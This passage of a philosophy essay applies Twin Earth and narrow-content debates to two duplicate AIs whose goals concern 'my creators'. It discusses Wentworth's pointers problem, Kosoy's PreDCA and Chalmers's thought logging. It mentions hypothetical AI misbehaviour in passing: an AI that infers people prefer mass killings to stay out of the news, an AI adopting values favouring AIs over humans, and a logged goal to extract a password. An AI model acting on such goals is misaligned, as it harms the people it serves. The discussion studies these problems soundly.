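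Fred Dretske conceded more to Fodor than Lalor does. A brick from Hoboken doesn't break a window *because* it comes from Hoboken, and Dretske worried that what a belief is about might be just as irrelevant to what it causes. To give content a role, he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The triggering cause is the fall in temperature. The structuring cause is what somebody did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than, say, the washing machine. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes of that movement.

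B1's question about the pump triggers A1's answer. A1 responds to such questions as it does because of its training, in which B1's workers ranked its earlier answers. For A2, B2's workers did the ranking. The two AIs therefore have different structuring causes even though they have the same structure, and Dretske thought that content belongs in explanations that appeal to structuring causes.

Ludwig objects that, on Dretske's theory, a state has content only once learning has given it control over behaviour, so the content can't explain how it gained that control. In A1's case, the rankings explain the structure, and we can describe them without saying whom the resulting goal is about. Ludwig also points out that a belief's effects depend on the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall. A goal could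 likewise lead A1 to do things that no worker ever ranked, and its training history would explain those less well.

Even if Dretske can answer these objections, Fodor's side can accept that training explains how the AIs came to be as they are. Buller argues in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* that evolutionary explanations can refer to past environments without making the resulting psychological states wide.

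### When each AI can reach only its own site

B1 presumably cares less about how to classify A1's goal than about whether A1 will help. Suppose that A1 can provide up to 10 units of help, all of it at its own site. Let h1 be the help that B1 receives and h2 the help that B2 receives. A1 might assign value to outcomes in any of these ways:

- If its goal is about the particular people in B1, the value is h1.
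- If its goal is about everyone who fits a purely qualitative description of B1, the value is h1 + h2.
- If its goal is about whoever uses A1's own terminal, the value is h1 as long as B1 uses it.

A1 can change h1 but not h2, so including h2 in the sum doesn't change which action is best. On every version of the goal, A1 should give B1 all 10 units. This is still the best choice if A1 reasons that its duplicate will do the same, because h2 then goes up along with h1.

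The result depends on what A1 wants for the people its goal is about. If it wanted only that *at least one* team like B1 do well, and it believed that B2 was already doing well, it might not help B1. Relying on that belief would be risky, since A2 could be neglecting B2 for the same reason. If A1 cared only about its score, it would help B1 only as far as the score reflected B1's interests.

### Ten units of help for two teams

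Now suppose someone builds a replica of B1's laboratory and its staff across the road, and connects the replica laboratory to A1. Call the replica staff R. They are just like the members of B1 and seem to remember building A1, although they didn't. A1 still has 10 units of help but can now divide them between B1 and R.

To calculate the best division, we need to know how much good each unit does. Suppose that x units are worth √x to the team that receives them, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. If B1 gets x units and R gets the rest:

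- A goal about the people in B1 has the value √x. This is highest at x = 10, where it is about 3.16.
- A goal about everyone who fits the description has the value √x + √(10 − x). This is highest at x = 5, where it is about 4.47, compared with 3.16 if one team gets everything.
- A goal about whoever uses A1's terminal gives all 10 units to the team that is using it.

| What the goal is about | If B1 is using A1's terminal | If R is using A1's terminal |
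|---|---|---|
| The particular people in B1 | 10 units to B1 | 10 units to B1 |
| Everyone who fits B1's description | 5 units to each team | 5 units to each team |
| Whoever uses A1's terminal | 10 units to B1 | 10 units to R |

The even split depends on each extra unit doing less good than the one before. If every unit did the same amount of good, a goal about everyone who fits the description would give A1 no reason to prefer one division to another.

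The table also assumes that A1 knows which team is which. For that it needs some evidence, such as an unbroken camera record of B1's movements. Suppose the cameras fail overnight, and in the morning there is one team in the east building and one in the west. Let p be the probability, by A1's estimate, that the east team is B1. If x is now the number of units for the east team, a goal about the people in B1 has the expected value

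p√x + (1 − p)√(10 − x)

which is highest when x = 10p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). If p is 0.75, the east team gets 9 units and the west team gets 1. If p is 0.5, each team gets 5 units, exactly as it would if A1 wanted to help everyone who fits the description. So even a choice between B1 and its replica might not reveal which goal A1 has.

We can't determine from externalism alone which row of the table describes A1. Even if A1's goal is about B1 because B1 trained it, the network might recognise people only by their faces and voices. It would then help both teams equally, and B1 would get 5 units whether or not an externalist called this a mistake.

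Networks that followed different rows would have different causal powers by Fodor's biceps test, because they would act differently in the same situation. A1 and A2 would still have the same powers, because if a replica of B2's laboratory appeared across the road from A2 and everything else matched, A2 would divide its help exactly as A1 did.

### The pointers problem

The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth describes a more general form of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u. The inputs X are variables in the person's model of the world, and most are latent, which means the person infers them instead of observing them directly. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the raw light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how things really are. Someone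 who hopes that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily wants this to be true, even if she will never find out.

The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, these variables correspond to, and what it means for them to correspond. Some may correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. In other cases an AI might optimise the wrong thing. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news.

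If A1 has a variable for how well its creators are doing, the table's three rows give different answers to what that variable corresponds to. Wentworth suggests that the concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that occurs in many places, which even an alien could recognise because examining one tree gives information about others. This is a reasonable account of a concept like "tree", but it doesn't distinguish B1 from R, since examining one team would tell A1 a great deal about the other. The variable can correspond to B1 alone only if something connects it to a particular place or history.

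Wentworth also observes that people's choices can't show how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices will never affect. Before the replica appeared, A1's choices had no effect on B2, so A1 would have treated B1 the same way whether or not it also cared about B2.

B1's members might not be able to settle the matter by saying what they want, either. When they trained A1 to help them, they had probably never considered whether "us" included replicas. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into premodern thinkers' picture of the world. An AI that relies on people's own model of the world may make bad predictions, but the variables that their values depend on may not be defined in a better model.

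### Copying a value that contains "us"

In *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, Phil Goetz discusses the related problem of what happens when an AI copies values that refer to the people who hold them. Goetz uses a traditional distinction between three kinds of attitude. Suppose Ana wants to hire the best plumber in town. Her desire is de re if it is about a particular plumber she has in mind, and de dicto if it is about whoever fits the description. A de se desire is about oneself as oneself, such as Ana's desire that she herself have hot water.

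An AI that observes people will notice that they care about humans. Goetz thinks it could interpret this value in three ways:

- On the de re reading, people care about humans in particular, and an AI that adopts the value will care about humans too.
- On the de dicto reading, people care about whatever meets some condition that humans meet. An AI that adopts this value may decide that AIs meet the condition better.
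- On the de se reading, people care about "us". An AI that adopts this value will care about AIs.

Goetz thinks the de se reading is the most likely to be true of people, because evolution favours creatures that care about their own kind. On the de re reading, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the species people care about is their own.

If A1 learned its values by watching B1's members look after one another, it would give all 10 units to B1 on the de re reading and 5 to each team on the de dicto reading. On the de se reading, A1 could spend the 10 units on itself or on other AIs, a possibility missing from the table. But copying a de se value doesn't always turn out badly for B1. Suppose an engineer in B1 wants to help her own creators. A1 would help B1 if it copied the rule, but would help the engineer's parents if it copied the referent.

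One commenter replied that the de se mistake would not arise in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what someone wants from what they do. The method starts with a model of the world in which the person is one of the objects. If the AI watches "human24" trying to get a cookie, it will learn the goal that human24 gets a cookie, not that the AI itself gets one, unless its designers make a special effort to have it learn otherwise. The commenter accepted that there might be a problem with vaguer plans to have an AI learn human values and then want the same things.

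Goetz answered that the cookie example makes the problem look too easy. Whether someone wants a cookie depends on how hungry they are and how healthy the cookie is, so the AI has to understand why human24 wants it before it can help sensibly. People also often want an AI to act as they would, not just to want them to get something.

The commenter is probably right about the simple case, because an AI whose model already represents the person separately from itself has no reason to confuse the two. But B1 trained A1 by rewarding its answers rather than by inverse reinforcement learning. Even with inverse reinforcement learning, the AI would need a way to decide who counts as human24. Suppose a replica of human24 walks in and asks for the cookie. An AI that recognises people by their faces would give the replica the cookie, while one that had kept human24 in view throughout would save it for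 the original.

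## Internalist accounts: one shared content, two sets of builders

Most internalists can accept that "my creators" refers to B1 when A1 uses it and to B2 when A2 does. Many of them hold that the two AIs still think the same thing, and that this shared content is what matters for psychology. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, two critics of internalism, call such internalists "ecumenical" because they concede that duplicates can differ in the content we ordinarily report with sentences like "Oscar believes that water is wet". "Sectarian" internalists think duplicates share this ordinarily reported content too.

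An ecumenical internalist has to say what content A1 and A2 share. It can't be a claim about B1, because A2's thought isn't about B1, and it can't be a claim about B2, because A1's thought isn't about B2.

### Belief as self-ascription

David Lewis gave an influential answer in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagined two gods who know every fact about what their world is like, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which god he is, so they must lack some knowledge that isn't about the world as a whole.

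Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who learned that he lived on the tallest mountain would ascribe to himself the property of living there. Ordinary beliefs about the world also fit this account, since someone who believes that snow is white ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where snow is white.

On this account, if A1 and A2 both think "My creators are in danger", each ascribes to itself the property of having creators who are in danger. A1 is right if B1 is in danger, and A2 is right if B2 is. Lewis discussed a similar case of John Perry's, in which a man called Heimson believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis thought that if everything in Heimson's head matched what was in Hume's, the two would have the same belief, because each would ascribe to himself the property of being Hume, even though only Hume would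 be right.

Desires can have this kind of content too. If A1's goal is de se, A1 aims to be a system whose creators are doing well, and A2 has the same aim.

### One function, two values

Philosophers often model de se content with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual marked as the centre, usually at a particular time. Jackson uses them to defend internalism in *Narrow Content and Representation*. When he and his duplicate each believe that there is an apple on their own head, each belief concerns the space above the believer's head, so one can be true and the other false. But both men represent themselves in the same way, so their beliefs have the same content, namely the set of centred worlds with an apple above the head of the individual at the centre.

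For the two AIs, we can write the shared content of "my creators" as a function of a world w and an individual x:

f(w, x) = the people who built x in w

If w is the world that contains both laboratories, then f(w, A1) = B1 and f(w, A2) = B2. The function resembles Kaplan's character, but it belongs to a thought rather than to a phrase in a public language.

The thought "My creators are in danger" is true at (w, x) if the people in f(w, x) are in danger in w. Suppose a fire has just started in B2's building and has not yet affected A2's inputs. The AIs are still duplicates, but the thought is true at (w, A2) and false at (w, A1).

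We can describe goals in the same way. In the case of the replica staff R, each of A1's three possible goals corresponds to a different function:

| Function | Value for A1 | Value for A2 | Value for A1 when R is using its terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who built x | B1 | B2 | B1 |
| Everyone who fits B1's general description | B1 and B2 | B1 and B2 | B1, B2 and R |
| Whoever is using x's terminal | B1 | B2 | R |

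Whichever function A1 has, A2 has too. So an internalist can describe an AI that is loyal to B1 and not to R without mentioning B1 in the content of its goal. The first function picks out B1 and not R because R did not build A1. The AI might still fail to tell B1 and R apart, but that would be a mistake about who built it.

Many other functions would also give B1 for A1, such as "the people who usually talk to x". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents faces a difficulty because nearly any function would seem to qualify, including some that no mind could use. We need a way to find out which function a thinker has.

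David Chalmers defines a thought's narrow content by what the thinker would conclude if the world turned out to be various ways. A scenario is a complete specification of how things might be, as far as one can tell without any experience. Chalmers says a thought "endorses" a scenario if we would accept the thought as true once we accepted that the scenario is actual. The thought's narrow content is the set of scenarios it endorses. If I came to accept that XYZ had always filled Earth's lakes, I would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. So the narrow content of "The lakes contain water" does not rule out Twin Earth.

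This method suggests an experiment in which A1 is given convincing evidence that Brightwell's engineers built it and that B1 only bought it. If A1 then calls those engineers "my creators", the content is about whoever built it. If A1 keeps using the phrase for the people it usually talks to, the content is something else. The experiment would have the same result on A2, so nobody would need to know which AI they were testing.

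The method depends on what the AI would do, which its internal state alone may not determine. Chalmers discusses Justin Fisher's example of creatures whose brains work normally only when a pulse of cosmic rays hits them every hundredth of a second. Such a creature's brain could momentarily be exactly like that of a creature that evolved without the pulses, even though one was driving a car and the other playing the saxophone. Chalmers responds by moving to dispositional internalism, on which duplicates must also have the same tendencies to go from one internal state to another. This matters for AIs because a file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, and two programs could do different things with the same file. A1 and A2 meet the stricter condition because they also run the same program.

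### Whether A1's belief is about B1

An externalist might object that A1's belief is about B1 and A2's is about B2, and that two beliefs about different people can't have the same content. Jackson replies that "about" has two senses. Suppose he hears a man he can't identify talking on the phone in the next room. The man is Fred, so in one sense Jackson's belief that a man is on the phone is about Fred. But the belief would still be true if another man were on the phone instead. Jackson holds that differences in content are differences in what the world must be like for a belief to be true, and in that sense his belief isn't about Fred.

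A1 seems to be in the same position. Its belief is true only if whoever built A1 is in danger, and the builders could have been people other than B1. One could reply that A1 has dealt with B1 throughout its training, while Jackson has only heard a voice through a wall. But everything A1 has learned about its builders is equally true of B2. An internalist will say that A1 therefore knows its builders only as the people who stand in a certain relation to it. An externalist will say that A1's thought can be about B1 in particular because of their years of contact, even if A1 has no information that distinguishes B1 from its duplicates.

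Jackson tries to show that Twin Earth does not favour the externalist. He considers four things that "water" might mean:

- any substance with water's familiar properties
- the one natural kind that has those properties
- any natural kind that has them
- the kind that has them and stands in a certain relation to the speaker

If both planets are in one world, the first and third meanings cover both H2O and XYZ, whichever twin is speaking. On the second, "water" refers to nothing, because there are two such kinds. Only the fourth gives Putnam's result that Oscar refers to H2O and his twin to XYZ. But it also makes the content centred, so the twins can share it. Burge denies that "water" is an indexical. He would say the list omits the right answer, that Oscar's word refers to H2O because he and his community have been in contact with H2O.

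Jackson's most interesting reply uses a case without contact. Chemists on Earth notice a gap in the periodic table and correctly infer that there is an element, which they call "elusium", that never interacts with them. Chemists on Twin Earth do the same, but their element is a different one. The two words seem to refer to different elements, though neither group has had contact with either. Jackson thinks only centring can explain this. The example shows that a difference in reference doesn't always depend on contact, but it leaves open whether contact matters when it exists, as it does between A1 and B1.

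Internalists also have a positive argument from rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Kripke's story of Pierre, who grows up in France believing "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English there without translating, and decides that London is not pretty, never finding out that it is the same city as Londres. His beliefs contradict each other if we describe them by the city they are about, but he hasn't reasoned badly. A natural explanation is that the two beliefs differ in narrow content. Similarly, A1 might know B1's laboratory both by the name "Larkfield" and from unlabelled photographs, and believe that Larkfield is on fire but that the building in the photographs is not.

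Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre sees it, but he doesn't think the description has to be narrow. His reply applies to the AIs too. To explain why A1 isn't being irrational, we have to distinguish between two of A1's beliefs, which doesn't require A1 and A2 to share any content.

### The history of a name as part of its content

For names, the usual internalist solution is causal descriptivism, on which the causal-historical chain behind a name is part of what the speaker thinks. On this view, "Larkfield" means something like "the laboratory at the start of the chain that led to my use of this name". This gives another function that A1 and A2 share:

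g(w, x) = the laboratory at the start of the chain behind x's use of "Larkfield" in w

Let L1 be B1's laboratory and L2 be B2's. Then g(w, A1) = L1 and g(w, A2) = L2. To see how one thought can have both a shared content and a separate one, take the thought "Larkfield is on fire" and two possible worlds, each containing both laboratories:

| | World where only L1 is on fire | World where only L2 is on fire |
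|---|---|---|
| A1's thought | True | False |
| A2's thought | False | True |

Each row gives the wide content of one AI's thought. A1's is true wherever L1 is on fire, and A2's is true wherever L2 is. The shared content is the rule that generates the rows. Chalmers calls the shared content the primary intension and the wide content the secondary intension. Philosophers call such theories two-dimensional because they distinguish these two kinds of content. Jackson accepts the distinction only for language, while Chalmers also applies it to thought.

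Jackson concedes that many words are wide, meaning that what they refer to in other possible worlds depends on facts outside the speaker's head. But he denies that the beliefs we express with them are wide. If he decided to call the man in the next room "Harry", and that man was Fred, the name would refer to Fred even in hypothetical cases where Fred is somewhere else. Yet choosing the name would not change what Jackson believes about the next room, except that he would also believe he had named someone.

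Many people use names successfully without ever having thought about causal chains, so it is doubtful that such a description is part of what they think. Jackson answers with an example in which someone asks the leader of an expedition to find Atlantis how she will know when she has found it. She replies that, according to recent philosophy, she doesn't need an answer. That would be bizarre, because she must have some idea of what Atlantis is like to decide where to sail. Jackson infers that our confidence in a sentence such as "Larkfield is on fire" always depends on our confidence in some sentence of the form "The so-and-so is on fire", since we can recognize an object only by its properties.

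He contrasts the expedition with homing pigeons, which find their way by some cue, perhaps the Earth's magnetic field, without knowing they are using it. It is unclear whether A1 is more like the expedition or the pigeons. A1 might have learned from its training data to produce "Larkfield" in the right places without representing the laboratory as the source of the name. In that case, the causal descriptivist would attribute to A1 a thought it doesn't have. We could investigate this by checking whether evidence about where its documents came from changes what A1 says about Larkfield.

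In *Intentionality* (1983), the American philosopher John Searle proposed a more local version of the idea. He argued that a visual experience represents its object as the cause of that very experience. Oscar's word "water" could then mean whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing this experience. The corresponding content for A1 would be "whoever caused this very state".

Searle thought that such contents are in the head, but also that Oscar and his twin mean different things, because "this very experience" picks out a different experience in each man. Yli-Vakkuri (2017), in *Semantic externalism without thought experiments*, finds it natural to class Searle as an internalist. But if narrow content is defined as content that duplicates must share, only the general rule is narrow. If the content includes the particular state, A1 and A2 have different contents, even though both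 contents are in the head.

The description "whoever caused this very state" also fits too many people, since the causes of A1's state range from the workers who ranked its answers to the people who made its chips. A usable description has to specify what kind of cause matters.

### An AI that looks for its precursors

The AI-alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has tried to define that kind of cause mathematically. Her proposal, PreDCA (short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance"), describes an AI that would work out which agents were responsible for its existence and then act on their preferences. The proposal is theoretical, and parts of it still need new mathematics.

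PreDCA builds on a theory of agents that reason about physics and computation together. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to determine, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out. On this approach, a program is running somewhere if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different.

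Let G be the AI's program and H another agent. H is a precursor of G if there is some policy, or rule for choosing actions, such that G would never have run if H had followed it. The lead engineer in B1 seems to meet this condition, because she could have cancelled A1's training. The AI then proceeds as follows:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe that it takes seriously, it finds its precursors.
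2. If any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis, which probably describes a simulation that someone has designed to mislead it.
3. It decides which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. It acts on a combination of those humans' preferences.

Since the precursors are agents from before the AI existed, it can't make its task easier by changing what they want.

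The definition includes far too many people. The engineer's grandmother, for example, could also have prevented A1 from running by having no children. Kosoy therefore suggested a way to find the user, rather than every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. It depends on how soon each precursor could receive a signal sent by the AI when it starts running and get a reply back. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor whose reply could arrive first. At the speed of light, the round trip takes about 13 nanoseconds for someone two metres away and about 2.6 seconds for someone on the Moon.

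Kosoy measures influence by mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. Here, it is how much the AI's actions would reveal about what H observes if the AI acted at random. A user can see every symbol on the screen, but the AI's sensors can't detect every nerve signal in the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value where only the user should qualify, and choosing the agent with the strongest connection.

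Applying the definition to A1 and A2 requires inference. They run the same program, so G stops running only if it stops at both sites. If B1's engineer had cancelled A1's training and nothing else had changed, G would still have run in B2's laboratory. On this reading, neither team is a precursor, because neither could have stopped G at both sites. Kosoy later suggested that the AI should discard any hypothesis under which it finds no user. A1 would then discard the correct hypothesis.

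But PreDCA treats agents as programs too. If we can describe each team by a program, B1 and B2 run the same one, since they are duplicates. If this program had followed a different policy, both teams would have acted differently and G would not have run anywhere, so the program is a precursor. The definition therefore picks out the program that the two teams share with every other duplicate team.

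The next step would not separate the teams either. PreDCA infers what an agent wants by considering possible utility functions U, which assign values to outcomes:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as H's own policy)

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes U. The formula favours simple utility functions that H's behaviour serves unusually well. B1 and B2 are the same H, so the formula gives the same result for both.

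Choosing the nearest precursor helps only if we specify where to measure from. If we start from the machine in B1's laboratory, B1 is nearest and B2 is far beyond the reach of any signal. If we start from the program G, a change in its output appears on both teams' screens at once, so both are equally near. To pick out B1 alone, PreDCA would need to refer to one particular machine, which would play the same role as x in f(w, x).

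### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, in *Narrow content*, argue that narrow content can't serve the purposes internalists have for it. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarise the book as concluding that every version of internalism is either false or pointless. Narrow content would be worth having only if it satisfied some structural condition, such as determining when a thought is true, or helped to explain something, such as rational thought or action.

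The book's central argument concerns truth. Sawyer, in *The Nature of Content*, sets out the steps. If duplicates share a content but one has a true thought and the other a false one, the content must be true relative to something that differs between them. Each example shows that the internalist's list of such things is too short:

- Oscar and his twin can live in the same world, so the content must be true relative to an agent as well as a world.
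- Loop Lady lives the same hundred years over and over, alternately on Earth and on Twin Earth. She is one agent, so the list needs times too.
- If Loop Lady is a time traveller, the list also needs her personal time, which is time as she would measure it herself.
- Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on his left and a waxwork of Fine on his right, and he thinks "Kit is human" with each half of his brain. One thought is true and the other false, although the agent and the time are the same, so the list needs locations.
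- Mirror Angel is like Mirror Man but has no location.

The internalist seems committed to saying that a content is true or false only relative to a particular thought. This is a serious drawback. Normally, two thoughts with the same content are either both true or both false, at least in one mind at one time, but on this view one could be true and the other false. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists.

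In an AI version, suppose someone builds a system, A3, from two identical modules. The first learned the name "Larkfield" from documents about L1, and the second from matching documents about L2. Both modules represent Larkfield as being on fire, but only L2 is on fire. Only the second module is right, so g(w, A3) has no single value.

The problem affects the name but not "my creators". If A3 as a whole is the thinker, both modules' thoughts about "my creators" concern whoever built A3, so f still works. An internalist could deal with the name by making each module a separate centre, or follow Searle and make the particular state the centre. Treating modules as centres is less strange for an AI than for a person, because the two modules could run on separate machines. But the problem would return if someone built a smaller Mirror Man inside a single module.

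Sawyer agrees with Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne that narrow content has no important role in psychology, but she thinks their argument fails. She relies on Burge's view of cases like Alfred's apple, on which Alfred's thought applies a fragment, "that is wholesome", to the apple in front of him. The fragment is true *of* a sound apple and false *of* a rotten one, but it isn't true or false by itself. Mirror Man likewise applies one fragment to two things, and nobody has to list what its truth is relative to. In *Reply to Pietroski*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that Mirror Man is still a problem for a critic who gives up the idea that contents determine what thoughts are true of.

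If Sawyer is right, examples about particular people and objects can't settle whether contents are narrow. We also have to ask whether the concepts in the fragment depend on the thinker's surroundings. For A1 and A2, the fragment would contain the concept of a creator. Since the communities around the two AIs use the word "creator" in the same way, even an externalist like Burge should accept that the AIs share the concept. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also finds the book's framework unsuitable, but he thinks a more traditional one strengthens the case against internalism.

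### An argument from truth

Yli-Vakkuri also offers a short argument for externalism that doesn't need Twin Earth. Its premises are that corresponding beliefs of duplicates can differ in truth value, and that a belief always has the same truth value as its content. Together they imply that duplicates' beliefs can differ in content.

For the two AIs, let b1 be A1's belief that its creators are in danger and b2 be A2's corresponding belief. Write v for truth value and c for content. With the fire in B2's building, the argument is:

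1. v(b1) ≠ v(b2), since B2 is in danger and B1 is not.
2. v(b1) = v(c(b1)) and v(b2) = v(c(b2)).
3. If c(b1) = c(b2), then v(b1) = v(b2), which contradicts step 1.
4. So c(b1) ≠ c(b2).

The argument is valid, so an internalist has to reject a premise. Anyone who thinks that f gives the content of "my creators" will reject the second, because such a content has no truth value until we specify a centre. Yli-Vakkuri anticipates this reply and says it leads to absurdity, because it allows that Jones's belief that Antwerp is in Belgium could be false even if Antwerp is in Belgium. An internalist might instead say that it makes no sense to call a content simply true. But Yli-Vakkuri points out that John MacFarlane, a leading relativist about truth, has defined an ordinary word "true" for contents whose truth is relative.

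An ecumenical internalist can avoid the absurdity by distinguishing two contents, as Jackson does. The words after "that" in "Jones believes that Antwerp is in Belgium" give the wide content, which has the same truth value as the belief. The belief also has a shared content, which is true or false only at a centre. Yli-Vakkuri defines the content of a belief as whatever the words after "that" specify, so his argument shows at most that this content is wide, which ecumenical internalists already accept. The argument threatens sectarian internalists more, because they think the words after "that" give a content that duplicates share.

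Sawyer (2018), in *Is there a deductive argument for semantic externalism?*, replies that on standard versions of internalism, no single belief can satisfy both premises. Her account of indexical thought suggests why. If a belief is indexical, it can be true when one duplicate holds it and false when the other does, but its content is only a fragment with no truth value. The content of a non-indexical belief does have a truth value, but an internalist will deny that this value can differ between duplicates. Someone who disagrees about non-indexical beliefs would need an example, and if they used Twin Earth, the obvious one, the argument would depend on the thought experiment after all.

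### Reading goals from an AI's internals

The choice between wide and shared content matters in practice to people who study AI systems. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to learn what AI systems believe and want, not only which concepts are active in them. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if it represents that some disaster happens, we would need to know whether it is predicting the disaster or aiming at it. As a long-term challenge, he proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record an AI's goals, judgements and probabilities over time, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess."

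He uses "goal" broadly enough to avoid the question of whether AIs have minds. In this sense even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70.

Externalism makes such a log harder to produce, because if what a system thinks depends on its surroundings, nobody can work it out from the internal computations alone. Chalmers suggests three responses. Researchers could give the logging system information about the AI's environment, though it isn't obvious which facts to include, and some may be unknown. They could record only narrow content. Or they could use environmental facts where they have them and narrow descriptions elsewhere, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes.

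The case of A1 and A2 gives some support to this view. A logging system that examined only their internals could write "Goal: help my creators" for both, and B1's staff would know whom that meant. The narrow entry would also contain information that the wide one omits. Until a replica appears, B1 benefits equally from an AI that wants to help its builders and one that wants to help whoever is using its terminal. These goals correspond to different functions, so a complete narrow log would distinguish them.

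Narrow entries would be less useful for goals about outsiders. Suppose the log contained "Goal: get the password from the person called Marsh", and A1's training data mentioned several people with that name. B1's staff would want to know which Marsh to warn. If the log didn't describe Marsh well enough, they would have to trace the name back through the training data.

When Chalmers wrote, the available methods were also far from producing such a log. He noted that probes work better for belief-like states than for goals. Later probes by Arghal and colleagues located the goal square, but that is information about the model's surroundings and doesn't by itself show that the model was trying to reach the square.

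## Objections to the thought experiment itself

Most of the philosophers discussed so far accept Putnam's story about the twins but disagree about what follows from it. Others question the story itself, including whether the twins say the same word, where a thinker ends and the surroundings begin, and whether ordinary speakers share Putnam's verdict. Paul Tappenden denies that the story contains two thinkers.

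### Whether the twins say the same word

In *‘Water’ and ‘Water’*, Miller (2025) argues that Twin Earth supports externalism only if Oscar and his twin utter the same word. If they utter different words, the difference in meaning is no surprise. Miller thinks the twins would also no longer be psychologically alike, because the words a person knows are part of their psychology. He makes the same objection to Burge's arthritis example.

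Putnam therefore needs some account of what makes two utterances the same word. Miller goes through the candidates:

- They might be the same word if they mean the same thing. But Putnam's conclusion is that the twins' utterances differ in meaning.
- They might be the same word if they sound alike. The twins do sound alike when they speak at the same moment. But Oscar with a cold sounds different from Oscar in good health, and he hasn't switched to another word.
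- They might be the same word if they go back to the same origin. But "water" began separately on each planet, so there are two origins, however alike. Kaplan later proposed that a word is a long-lasting thing whose stages are individual utterances. This gives the same result, because the stages of one word need a common ancestor.
- There might be no words at all apart from individual utterances that resemble each other. Then the twins don't share a word, because resemblance isn't identity.

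Some philosophers think nothing informative explains why two utterances are the same word. Putnam could agree and simply insist that the twins use the same word, but Miller says this won't persuade anyone who doubts externalism. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, had raised a related worry that if all the words on the two planets differ in meaning, the two communities speak different languages that merely sound the same.

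One reader of Miller's own summary of the paper reasonably asked where Putnam relies on the assumption about words, since Putnam needs the twins to be in the same narrow psychological state, and we can describe that state by their brains and the sounds they make. Miller replies that if knowing a word is a relation to something outside the speaker, Putnam still has to say what that thing is. But if origins do distinguish words, Oscar and his twin know different words only because their planets have different histories, since nothing inside them differs. An internalist can't use that difference to explain away the difference in meaning, because it isn't internal either. Miller might accept this, since his target is the argument from Twin Earth and not externalism itself.

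Identical weights help with one of these problems. A language model's output is a series of numbered text fragments, and A1 and A2 produce the same series from the same inputs, without any variation in accent or health. But having the same form isn't enough to make their words the same, since even a single AI uses two different words spelled "bank". If origins distinguish words, then even "my" and "creators" are different words for the two AIs, because English arose separately in each region.

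The two-AI argument does not need a theory of words, because its conclusion is only that internal state does not determine reference. Miller's objection would matter only if we also claimed that one phrase has two meanings.

### Where the inside ends

Philosophers usually treat the skull or the skin as the boundary between what is internal and external to a thinker. *What Is Externalism?* (Farkas 2003) argues that this boundary is inadequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one difficulty is that it seems to leave no room for an internalist who thinks the mind isn't physical.

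An AI's boundary is even less clear. Its weights are presumably inside, but it may also depend on a system prompt, a set of files it can search and a camera. Two AIs with the same weights but different files would be duplicates only if the files were outside the boundary. A1 and A2 are alike inside any reasonable boundary, because their files, cameras and laboratories match too.

Farkas's other objection, in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* (2003), is a more serious one that presents externalists with a dilemma. If a feature of our surroundings affects how things are from our own point of view, then people who encounter different features also differ internally. If it doesn't, she sees no reason to think that it changes our concepts.

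Farkas's main example comes from Burge. Sebastian often sees small shadows on a surface. In another possible history he sees only small cracks, which look the same to him, and he would never touch the surface to check in either history. Burge concludes that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in the first history and the concept of a crack in the second. Farkas thinks he acquires the same concept in both, and that it covers shadows and cracks alike. Someone who has only seen cracks that were less than half a centimetre deep, or recent, or cold, doesn't have a concept that excludes other cracks. She rejects the principle that a concept covers only things that share some property with the examples a person learned it from, even when that property makes no difference to the person.

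An externalist can reply that Sebastian doesn't care what is behind the look of the surface, whereas Oscar uses "water" for whatever is the same liquid as his samples. The hidden structure therefore matters to Oscar, even though he can't examine it.

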